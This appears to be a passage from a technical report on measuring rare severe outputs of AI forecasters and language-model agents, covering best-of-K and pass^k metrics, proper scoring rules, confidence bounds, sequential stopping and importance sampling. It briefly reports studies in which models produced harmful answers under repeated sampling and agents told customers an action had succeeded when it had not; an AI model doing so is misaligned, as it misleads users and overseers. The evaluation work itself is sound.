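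Even without the seventh output, the best-of-six error would return to 0.143 if the errors of the model's other outputs ranged from 0 to 0.9 instead of 0 to 1. A small gain in accuracy can therefore offset the effect of many severe outputs on the score.

The same construction works for code. If each program passes the tests half the time, pass@10 is 99.90%. Replacing a random tenth of the programs with ones that delete the user's files lowers it to 99.75%, and allowing two more attempts raises it to 99.92%. If the destructive programs replace only failing ones, pass@k does not change, because a program that prints the wrong number and a program that deletes files both count as failures.

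A good best-of-K score puts only a loose upper limit on the rate of severe outputs, meaning those with an error of at least M. If all K independent outputs are severe, the best-of-K error is at least M, so this cannot happen often when the expected score s is low. The severe-output rate is therefore at most (s/M)^(1/K). With M = 100, the limit is 34% for a best-of-six error of 0.143 and 68% for the clean model's best-of-20 error of 0.048. These limits are far too high to be useful, and in this example the limit gets weaker as K grows, even though the score improves.

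### Forecasts and actions

The construction assumes that a severe output does harm, which is often untrue of a forecast. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of aircraft, points out that an aircraft with a given recorded track may turn left, turn right, continue or enter a holding pattern. A predicted path that leads towards another aircraft is a warning that a controller would want to see.

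A forecast does harm when its error misleads whoever relies on it, and Ivanovic and Pavone's examples showed that equally large errors can differ in whether they do this. Farid, Veer and colleagues built a monitor that looks for the harmful errors while a self-driving vehicle is on the road (*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022).

The monitor calculates the planner's cost, which includes closeness to other road users, for each of many sampled predictions. It compares these costs with the cost the vehicle actually encounters, and raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than almost all the predicted ones. A danger that the forecaster predicted with a reasonable probability does not set off the alarm, because some of the predicted costs were also high.

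The monitor also makes mistakes. Farid and colleagues derive upper limits for its rates of false alarms and missed failures, but the two limits always add up to 100%. Suppose a failure means an actual cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution, and the monitor samples 100 predictions. If it raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as 99 of the predicted costs, the limits are 3.7% for false alarms and 96.3% for missed failures. If the threshold is 91 instead, the limits are 97.2% and 2.8%. In tests on recorded driving, both error rates were low at once, so the weakness is in the mathematical guarantee. But only about 90 of the 2,568 prediction periods (3.5%) contained a dangerous mistake.

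The reply about forecasts therefore explains why a dangerous prediction may be acceptable, but not why a good best-of-K score would show that a forecaster's mistakes are harmless. *Scene Compliant Trajectory Forecast with Agent-Centric Spatio-Temporal Grids* (2019) similarly noted that best-of-K measures recall (whether the true path is among the predictions) but not precision (how many of the predictions are good).

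A measure of danger can have the same defect if the evaluator applies it only to the best sample. The 2025 review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* reports that some researchers count collisions between predicted pedestrians in all k samples, while others count them only in the sample closest to the truth. The second method ignores every collision in the other k − 1 samples.

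That argument does not apply to a system that acts. When a language model sends a customer a message, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) issues a refund, the output is the action, so no later event can show that an abusive message was a sensible possibility to cover.

### Systems that choose one output

A system can generate K candidates and use a selector to deliver only the best, as when a developer runs tests to choose among K programs. If the selector never picks a severe output, the user never receives one, however many the model generates.

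How well this works depends on how often the selector makes mistakes. Suppose that the model produces severe outputs at a rate e, and that the selector checks candidates one at a time and delivers the first it accepts. It accepts a severe output with probability b and any other output with probability g. The severe-output rate among delivered outputs is

e·b / (e·b + (1 − e)·g)

With e = 10% and g = 90%, a selector that accepts 1% of severe outputs reduces the rate from 10% to 0.12%. The rate falls to 1.2% if the selector accepts 10% of them, and only to 5.8% if it accepts half. K does not appear in the formula, so generating more candidates makes the selector more likely to find one it accepts but does not make the accepted output safer.

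Generating more candidates improves the best-of-K score, but it can make the delivered output more dangerous if the selector delivers the highest-rated candidate. Suppose one output in 1,000 is severe but gets a higher rating than any acceptable output. The system delivers such an output whenever the candidates include one, which happens 0.6% of the time with six candidates and 9.5% of the time with 100.

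A selector's average accuracy may also be misleading, because severe outputs can cluster on inputs where the selector is weakest. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 medical questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half the models gave an answer the researchers classed as high-risk. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 gave a high-risk answer. Many models chose the same bad answer, so agreement among strong models also tended to fail on the questions that individual models got wrong. A selector that trusts the most common answer would fail on these questions, and the agreement would make the answer look reliable. The study compared different models, so it does not show how a selector would perform on repeated answers from one model, or how a separately trained classifier would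 perform.

Counting how often a selector runs doesn't test whether its decisions are right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines verifier coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadline, and notes that it doesn't measure whether those checks were sound. A selector that accepts everything could have 100% coverage.

Some actions also take effect before anyone can choose among them. A developer can test ten programs before using one, but an agent that issues ten refunds has already moved the money. The same paper warns that the usual formulas for repeated attempts assume that no attempt changes the outside world for later ones. Benchmarks meet this condition by resetting a simulated environment before each attempt. A deployed agent can meet it only if it first tries its actions where they have no real effects.

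If a developer relies on a selector, the safety claim is about the selector's output, so the evaluator has to test the whole system. The test must include inputs on which the model produces candidates with severe errors, because otherwise it can't show whether the selector rejects them. The model's best-of-K score then mainly indicates how often the selector has a good output to choose.

### Metrics that register bad outputs

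Several metrics do change when some of a model's outputs are bad:

- The largest error of K keeps the worst of K outputs where a best-of-K metric keeps the best.
- Worst-at-k does the same for ratings in which higher is better. The evaluator keeps the lowest of k ratings for each input and averages the results. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench uses this metric.
- Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.
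- A high quantile of the errors, such as the 90% quantile, is the smallest value that at least 90% of the errors do not exceed.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average of the worst fraction of errors, such as the worst 20%.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced pass^k. It argues that pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where tests can identify a correct solution, while customer service needs an agent that succeeds every time. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate for one task is

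C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the probability that k attempts picked from the n without replacement all succeed.

Suppose a model produces ten outputs for one input, with errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and 40 metres, and an error below 2 metres counts as a success. The table gives each metric for these errors and for the same errors with the largest increased to 4,000 metres. The entries for six outputs are averages over every possible choice of six from the ten.

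| Metric | Largest error 40 m | Largest error 4,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest of all ten | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Smallest of six | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |
| Pass@6 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 5.0 m | 401 m |
| Pass^6 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 90% quantile | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Largest of six | 25.5 m | 2,401 m |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 22.5 m | 2,003 m |
| Largest of all ten | 40 m | 4,000 m |

Pass^6 and the 90% quantile show that some outputs are bad, but not how bad the worst one is. Pass^k counts all failures equally, whatever their size, and a quantile doesn't depend on how large the errors beyond it are. CVaR depends on both the frequency and the size of bad outputs, which makes it the most informative single number here for someone worried about severe harm. But a CVaR of 22.5 metres could come from many moderate errors or a few extreme ones.

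To describe a model's worst outputs, CVaR also has to be calculated over individual outputs. *GContextFormer* (2025), a system for predicting vehicle paths, reports a CVaR that averages minFDE over the worst 20% of test cases. This captures cases where even the best prediction is poor. It misses a prediction with a large error if the model also made a good one for the same case, because minFDE counts only the best prediction.

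An estimate of pass^k from a few trials of one task can be far from the true value. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2% and a pass@8 of 100%, and *AgentWorld* describes the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The estimate is correct on average, but with 10 trials of one task it jumps from 2.2% after eight successes to 20% after nine and 100% after ten. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise.

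The largest of K errors grows with K, just as the smallest shrinks, so it is not an upper limit on the model's error. If errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the expected largest error is 2.4 with six outputs, 5.2 with 100 and 9.8 with 10,000, and it never stops growing. Language models show the same effect. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling draws harmful answers from models that usually refuse. Two worst-at-k scores are therefore comparable only at the same k. A test can also miss a rare failure. If one output in 10,000 is severe, a sample of 1,000 contains no severe outputs about 90% of the time, and no metric in the table can then detect the failure.

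These metrics can reward forecasters for the wrong behaviour. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps into the road 1% of the time, and that a forecast has an error of 1 whenever it does not match what happens. With six samples, a calibrated model has an expected largest error of 0.068, because any sample that wrongly includes the pedestrian raises the largest error to 1. A model that never predicts the pedestrian has an expected largest error of 0.010. Largest-of-K metrics suit systems whose outputs are actions, but for forecasts they favour samples that vary too little, which can hide the danger that the planner needs to know about.

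### Recent gaps between average and worst results

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently language models do office work such as changing bookings, updating insurance claims and granting access to software. Each of the 507 tasks ran in a simulated company with its own databases and a simulated customer, and every model attempted every task 20 times. After each attempt, automatic checks compared the final records with the required ones and looked for unwanted changes.

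| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.4%, meaning that it succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on that share of the tasks. It succeeded every time on only about one task in nine, so pass@20 alone can mislead readers about how reliably the model does the work.

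The average success rate does not determine pass^k. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all 20 attempts on only 0.03% of tasks. The actual figure is much higher, at 47.5%, because the model's successes are concentrated on tasks that it almost always completes. On the other 52.5% of tasks, it succeeded in 36% of attempts. A company could use such a model more safely if it could tell in advance which kind of task it had, although 20 successes are too few to rule out rare failures.

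Pass^k still does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by their main visible fault. In one category, the agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state, for example by updating the wrong customer. These made up 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's. Multiplying by the failure rates gives about 0.7% of all attempts for Claude Opus 5 and 2.9% for GPT-5.4, although their average success rates were almost equal (66.5% and 65.4%). For o3-pro, an older model, the figure is about 22%. These numbers are only a rough guide to severe outputs, because some wrong updates may be trivial and failures in other categories can also do harm, such as when an agent tells the customer that an action succeeded when it had not.

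A small gap between pass@k and pass^k shows that a model is consistent, but not whether it consistently succeeds or fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31% on one group of 48 tasks. On another group of 18 tasks, there was no gap because the model failed every attempt and both scores were zero. A report therefore needs to give both scores, not just the gap.

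Many evaluations have neither. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many papers that report only pass@1, often from a single run and usually without saying how many runs they used. A single run per task estimates the average success rate but doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time.

Medical benchmarks show similar gaps. HealthBench's developers scored answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on the benchmark is a third lower than the average. A drop of that size would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.40. A low score can mean that an answer left out useful information, not necessarily that it was dangerous.

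*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) compared the best and worst answers within each conversation, using real patients' questions and follow-ups. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's best answer in a conversation averaged 87.6 and its worst 39.1. For Claude Haiku the averages were 82.1 and 27.3, and in 28% of its conversations the answers ranged from fully correct to completely wrong. These gaps come partly from differences between the questions, since later questions may be harder and an early mistake can lead to others. They therefore don't measure how much repeated answers to one question vary, but a patient who asks several questions still receives both the best and the worst answers.

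### The energy score

The energy score, which Shahroudi and colleagues propose as a replacement for the best-of-K metric in forecasting, uses every output and is strictly proper. For an outcome y and two independent outputs X and X′ from the model, it is

E‖X − y‖ − ½·E‖X − X′‖

where E means the average over the model's outputs and ‖·‖ is distance. Lower is better. The first term is the average error. The second subtracts half the average distance between outputs, so that the model does not have to put all its outputs in one place to score well.

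For example, suppose the true position is 0 on a line. A model that always outputs 1 has an energy score of 1, the same as its ordinary error, because the second term is zero for any model that always gives the same output. A model that outputs 1 and −1 equally often has the same average error, but its outputs are on average 1 apart (0 half the time and 2 the other half), so its score is 0.5.

Unlike a best-of-K score, the energy score hardly depends on the number of samples. In the simulation by Shahroudi and Kull, the correct forecast's energy score for the whole path fell only from 16.1 to 15.7 hundredths of the simulation's unit of length as K rose from 50 to 300. The score of the forecast with too little spread fell from 16.4 to 16.1. The correct forecast scored better at every K, but only by 2 or 3%, and the faulty forecast with 300 samples tied with the correct one with 50.

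The energy score is a good way to compare whole distributions, but it is a poor detector of rare severe outputs. Suppose that a model's outputs follow the true distribution, except that one in 10,000 lands at a spot 1,000 metres away. Write e for this fraction and D for the distance. The average error rises by about e·D, or 0.1 metres. But the severe outputs also increase the distance between outputs. Exactly one of two outputs is severe with probability 2e(1 − e), so the term that the score subtracts rises by about e(1 − e)·D. The difference between the two is

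e·D − e(1 − e)·D = e²·D

With these numbers, the energy score worsens by 0.00001 metres. If the score varies by about a metre from one test case to the next, the average over 10,000 cases has a standard error of about a centimetre, a thousand times the change the evaluator is looking for. The second term makes the score proper, but it also cancels almost all the effect of the severe outputs on the average error. Another common proper score, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the true outcome, worsens by 0.0001 in this example, however far away the severe outputs land.

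This weakness affects every proper scoring rule. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, consider a forecast that mixes a fraction λ of a bad distribution F into the true distribution G. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for predicting P when outcomes follow Q. They prove that the mixture's expected penalty exceeds the true distribution's by at most

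λ/(1 − λ) · (S(G, F) − S(F, F))

The expression in brackets is the extra penalty for predicting G if reality followed F. It does not depend on λ, so the limit shrinks towards zero as the bad outputs become rarer. The proof uses the definition of a proper score twice. If outcomes followed the mixture, predicting the mixture would be at least as good as predicting G, and if they followed F, predicting F would be at least as good as predicting the mixture. Together, these facts limit how much worse the mixture can score than G when outcomes follow G. For λ = 1 in 10,000, the penalty can rise by at most about a ten-thousandth of the amount in brackets, and the energy score rises by much less than this.

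Two forecasts can therefore have almost identical expected scores even if one allows far more extreme outcomes than the other. Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes in the score does not solve this problem, and Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using a whole collection of proper scores does not solve it either. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which recommends proper scoring rules for evaluating predictions, also warns that small differences in expected score need not mean similar behaviour at the extremes.

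These results concern the extreme end of a distribution, such as the largest possible value or how quickly probabilities fall towards zero. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles and expected shortfall are less extreme and easier to evaluate. A suitable score can test a stated quantile, or a quantile and an expected shortfall together. A developer who specifies which fraction of outputs matters, such as the worst 1%, can therefore test claims about that fraction, given enough data.

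Allen and colleagues propose checking forecasts of extreme events in two parts. For a high threshold, such as 50 millimetres of rain, the evaluator first compares the predicted and actual frequency of rain above the threshold. Then, for days when rain exceeds the threshold, the evaluator compares the predicted and actual amounts above it. Both checks are necessary because a forecast can describe the size of extreme rainfall perfectly and still predict it ten times too often, or get the frequency right on average and the amounts badly wrong.

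A perfect result on such checks would show only that the forecast matches reality. For a system that acts, matching the data can be the wrong goal. If 1% of the human replies in a dataset are abusive, a language model gets the best expected energy score by writing abusive replies 1% of the time, and a model that never writes one scores slightly worse.

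## How many samples does a claim about rare severe outputs need?

To claim with 95% confidence that a model produces severe outputs less often than once in N, an evaluator needs about 3N independent outputs, none of them severe. For a rate of one in a million, that means about three million outputs, unless the evaluator uses a method that makes severe outputs more common during the test. Evaluators who report best-of-K scores typically draw between six and a few hundred outputs per input.

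### No severe outputs in n draws

Suppose that a model, with fixed sampling settings, produces a severe output for one input with probability p. If the draws are independent, n draws contain no severe output with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

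| Clean draws | Upper bound, 95% confidence | 3/n | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% | 54% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.46% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00015% |

Driving benchmarks usually draw six samples per input, and finding no severe outputs among them is very weak evidence that severe outputs are rare for that input. If a third of the model's outputs for that input are severe, six draws will still include none 9% of the time.

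The draws must be independent samples, not a chosen set. A hundred draws at a temperature of zero count as one because they are all identical. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a 2026 paper, therefore checked that its repeated answers came from new runs of the model rather than copies of an earlier answer. It found harmful answers at every temperature it tested and warns that three or fewer draws per prompt cannot rule out such answers.

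A few samples can be enough to show how a model usually behaves, but not to rule out rare severe outputs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared small samples with the majority verdict over 20 answers to each prompt. For one model, a single answer agreed with that verdict on 92.5% of prompts and three answers on 95%, so the paper recommends at least three. But a prompt with nine harmful answers out of 20 would still have a safe majority, and three clean answers are consistent with a harmful rate as high as 63%.

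Large samples uncover failures that small ones miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once at temperature 0, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1. The temperature accounts for some of this difference, but the share of requests with a harmful answer also rose steadily with the number of answers per request.

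### When some outputs are severe

The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the share of severe outputs is s ± 1.96·√(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share and n is the number of samples. If none of the samples is severe, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that severe outputs never occur. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that such formulas do not work for zero events.

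Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave a method that works for any count. If x of the n outputs are severe, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the p for which x or fewer severe outputs have a probability of 5%:

sum over k = 0, …, x of C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

With x = 0, this is the formula for a clean test. For large n, the bound is about 4.7/n with one severe output and 6.3/n with two. An evaluator who sees one severe output therefore needs about 4.7 million draws for a bound of one in a million. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied the method to repeated answers to a single prompt and found that the bounds rose sharply when harmful answers appeared.

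A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The upper limit solves the same equation with 0.025 in place of 0.05, and the lower limit is the p at which the probability of x or more severe outputs is 2.5%. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 language-model answers, or 3.6%, with an exact interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. For one of the models they found 3 in 90, almost the same share, but the interval is wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%.

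If none of n samples is severe, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, while the one-sided limit is about 3/n. An evaluator may use either but must choose before seeing the count, as StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* explains. Switching from the two-sided limit to 3/n whenever the count is zero lowers the confidence level to about 94% for some true rates.

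The exact method gives wider intervals than good approximate methods, as Thulin (2013) shows in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, so it needs more draws to support the same claim. The approximate methods have the right confidence level on average but can fall below it for particular rates. The Jeffreys bound, for example, is about 1.9/n after a clean test. If the true rate is 2/n, a clean test happens 13.5% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then too low. For a safety claim about rare events, the exact bound is worth the extra draws.

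### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if evaluators calculated such bounds in many valid tests, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound from one particular test. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistake the fundamental confidence fallacy.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models with 60 draws each. In 900 of them, 5% of outputs are severe, and the other 100 never produce a severe output. A clean test, with no severe outputs in the 60 draws, gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 4.9% on the severe rate. About 41 of the 900 bad models have a clean test by chance, as do all 100 good ones. Only 41 of the 1,000 bounds are wrong, which is within the 5% error rate that the procedure allows. But among the 141 models with a clean test, 29% have a severe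 rate above the bound.

A clean test can still be strong evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change the odds between two possible rates. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter, because a model with either rate would often pass (59% of the time at 0.1%).

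Small rates can matter a great deal when the harm is large or the system is heavily used. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, illustrate the difference between zero and almost zero with a test for a medical condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test has no false positives, every positive result is correct, but if it has one false positive in 13,000 people, only 4.9% of positive results are.

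### One input or the average over many

A driving benchmark with 10,000 scenes and six draws per scene produces 60,000 outputs. If none is severe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 20,000 on the rate of severe outputs. The best-of-six score cannot support this bound because it uses only the best output from each scene. The evaluator has to keep all 60,000 outputs and have each one judged for severity, and the judge's mistakes would weaken the bound.

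Even then, the figure applies only to the average rate over the scenes. If scene i has a severe-output rate of p_i, the probability of a clean test is the product of (1 − p_i)^6 over all scenes. This product is largest when every scene has the average rate, so the bound on the average holds however much the rates differ. Each scene has only six clean draws, which allow a rate of up to 39% for that scene.

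Suppose the model produces a severe output 10% of the time at one junction and never anywhere else. Its average rate is one in 100,000, and there is a 53% chance that the whole benchmark contains no severe outputs. In that case, the evaluator would correctly report an average below one in 20,000. But a commuter who drives through the junction twice a day would meet a severe output about every five days.

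The average also depends on how often each input occurs in use. If that junction made up 1% of real driving instead of one scene in 10,000, the average rate in use would be 0.1%, or 20 times the reported bound. Kaur points out that a clean test on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the rate for another mix unless the evaluator can justify an assumption that links them. For language models, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that even a harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

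Bounding the rate for every scene separately takes far more samples than bounding the average rate across scenes. For one scene, 299 clean draws are enough to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But 10,000 such claims would each have a 5% chance of error. To be 95% confident in all of them, the evaluator can divide the 5% equally among them, which takes 1,215 clean draws per scene, or about 12 million in total. A 1% bound on the average takes only 299 clean draws in total, each from a scene picked at random.

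In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) studies this choice for comparisons between two systems and finds that the number of samples needed for separate guarantees grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Hait recommends separate guarantees only if someone needs the result for each group. A developer could compromise by testing ten types of road. Bounding the average rate on each type at 0.1% would take about 53,000 clean draws in total, compared with 3,000 for the overall average.

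### Outputs that fail together

The bound of one in 20,000 applies to the 10,000 scenes in the benchmark. A developer usually wants the average rate over all the scenes a car might meet, and the benchmark is at best a random sample of those. For estimating that average, six draws from one scene give less information than one draw from each of six scenes, because a scene that makes the model fail once is likely to make it fail again. In the extreme case, a scene's six outputs are either all severe or all acceptable. The 60,000 outputs then give only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to one in 3,300.

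Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of draws per scene and ρ is the correlation between draws from the same scene. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1.5, so 60,000 outputs are worth about 40,000 and the bound is about one in 13,000. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and that evaluators should not put the reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula. A model in which the rate varies between inputs (a beta-binomial model) is more accurate, and gives about one in 16,000 here.

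Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no severe outputs. The cautious solution is to count each scene once and report one in 3,300, which is valid for any correlation within scenes. The scenes must still be independent of each other. Scenes cut from the same journey may fail together, as may prompts written from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

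A report also has to make clear whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the probability that a single response is harmful.

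### When to stop testing

All these bounds assume that the evaluator chose the number of draws before the test. Suppose instead that an evaluator who wants to claim a rate below 1% recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after every draw and stops as soon as it falls to 1%. The table gives the number of draws at which the evaluator would stop for each number of severe outputs. The last column gives the probability that the evaluator has made the claim by that draw when the true rate is exactly 1% and the claim is therefore false.

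| Severe outputs so far | Draws needed for a bound of 1% | Probability of a false claim by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 473 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 628 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 773 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 913 | 11.8% |

If the evaluator had fixed any one of these sample sizes in advance, the probability of a false claim would have been at most 5%. Stopping at the first opportunity more than doubles that probability within 913 draws. With no limit on the number of draws, a false claim eventually becomes certain.

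The simplest remedy is to fix the number of draws in advance and report the result whatever it is. An evaluator who wants to stop early can use an anytime-valid test, which *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) defines as one whose error probability stays below the stated level at any stopping time. One such test bets against the claim that the rate is 1% or more. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 after each acceptable output and by 0.1 after each severe one, and may stop and reject the claim when the stake reaches 20. If the rate is 1% or more, the stake does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If no severe outputs occur, this test needs 332 draws, compared with 299 when the number is fixed in advance. Each severe output adds about 255 draws.

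Some anytime-valid methods are much less suitable for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin of error that holds for every n at once:

√(ln(2·log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

With error probability δ = 0.05, a test that finds no severe outputs needs about 32,000 draws to bound their rate at 1%, because the margin does not shrink when the observed rate is close to zero.

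A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this for language models because the updated distribution does not depend on why the test stopped. That distribution can still be wrong if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence which questions come next. For rare events, the prior can also dominate the conclusion. A prior equivalent to 1,000 clean draws gives an upper limit of 0.3% before the test begins.

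None of these methods helps if an evaluator runs several tests and reports only the best result. Greenland, Senn and colleagues stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that every confidence level depends on how researchers selected the results they report. A model with a 1% rate of severe outputs passes a test of 299 draws only 5% of the time, but it has a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests. Kaur therefore proposes that developers publish their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, so that outsiders can check the reported results against the plan.

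## Can rare severe outputs be estimated without waiting for them to appear?

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare severe output from hundreds of samples, where ordinary testing would take many thousands. One method samples from a version of the model that fails more often and corrects for the difference. Another extrapolates from the riskiest inputs in a small test to those in a much larger set. A third adds up the exact probabilities of severe texts. All three can show that a model is more dangerous than ordinary tests suggest. But they seldom provide a useful upper bound, which an evaluator needs to claim that severe outputs are rarer than a stated rate.

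### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know the severe-output rate of a model p but draws samples from another model, q, which produces severe outputs more often. Let h(x) be 1 if the output x is severe and 0 otherwise. The rate for p is

sum over x of p(x)·h(x) = sum over x of q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the outputs of q, in which each severe output has a weight of p(x)/q(x). The evaluator can therefore draw n outputs from q and calculate

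(1/n) · sum over i = 1, …, n of h(x_i)·p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Statisticians call this importance sampling. To find a text's weight, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that each model gives to the text's tokens, so the method requires access to those probabilities.

For example, suppose p produces its only severe output with probability 1 in 10,000, and q produces it 20% of the time. Its weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from q are severe, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The standard error is about 9% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million draws for the same precision, and 500 ordinary draws would contain no severe output 95% of the time.

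Savings are smaller in practice because a model has many severe outputs and their weights vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied the method to its 313 harmful requests and five models, sampling from a more failure-prone version of each model. It drew 1,000 samples per request and compared the estimates with the share of harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. The estimates generally matched those shares with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

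The method also worked for harmless requests that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

The comparison does not check the lowest rates, because it leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary draws. For Olmo-3-7B, one of the five models, these made up 82% of the requests. For Phi-4, another of the five, the paper estimates a rate of 5 in a trillion for one request, which would take trillions of ordinary draws to confirm. The reference values are imprecise even for requests that did produce harmful answers. For example, 10 harmful answers in 10,000 draws gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

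### Kinds of failure that the samples miss

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q can produce every severe output that p can. In practice, q also has to produce each kind of severe output often enough for it to appear in the sample.

Suppose p has two severe outputs, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008. The failure-prone version produces A 20% of the time but B only once in 100,000 outputs. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. The usual standard error calculated from the samples is again only about 9%, so the result looks precise. In the other 0.5% of tests, B appears with a weight of 8, and the estimate is about 160 times the true rate. The average over all tests is correct, but an evaluator who runs one test will almost certainly report a rate that is far too low.

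Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using a small model that writes stories and a classifier that scores their toxicity. They set up importance sampling for stories scoring at least 5, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The table gives the estimated number of toxic stories per million.

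| Lowest score counted as toxic | About a million ordinary draws | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 45 |
| 4.5 | 66 | 53 |
| 4 | 122 | 78 |
| 3 | 289 | 121 |

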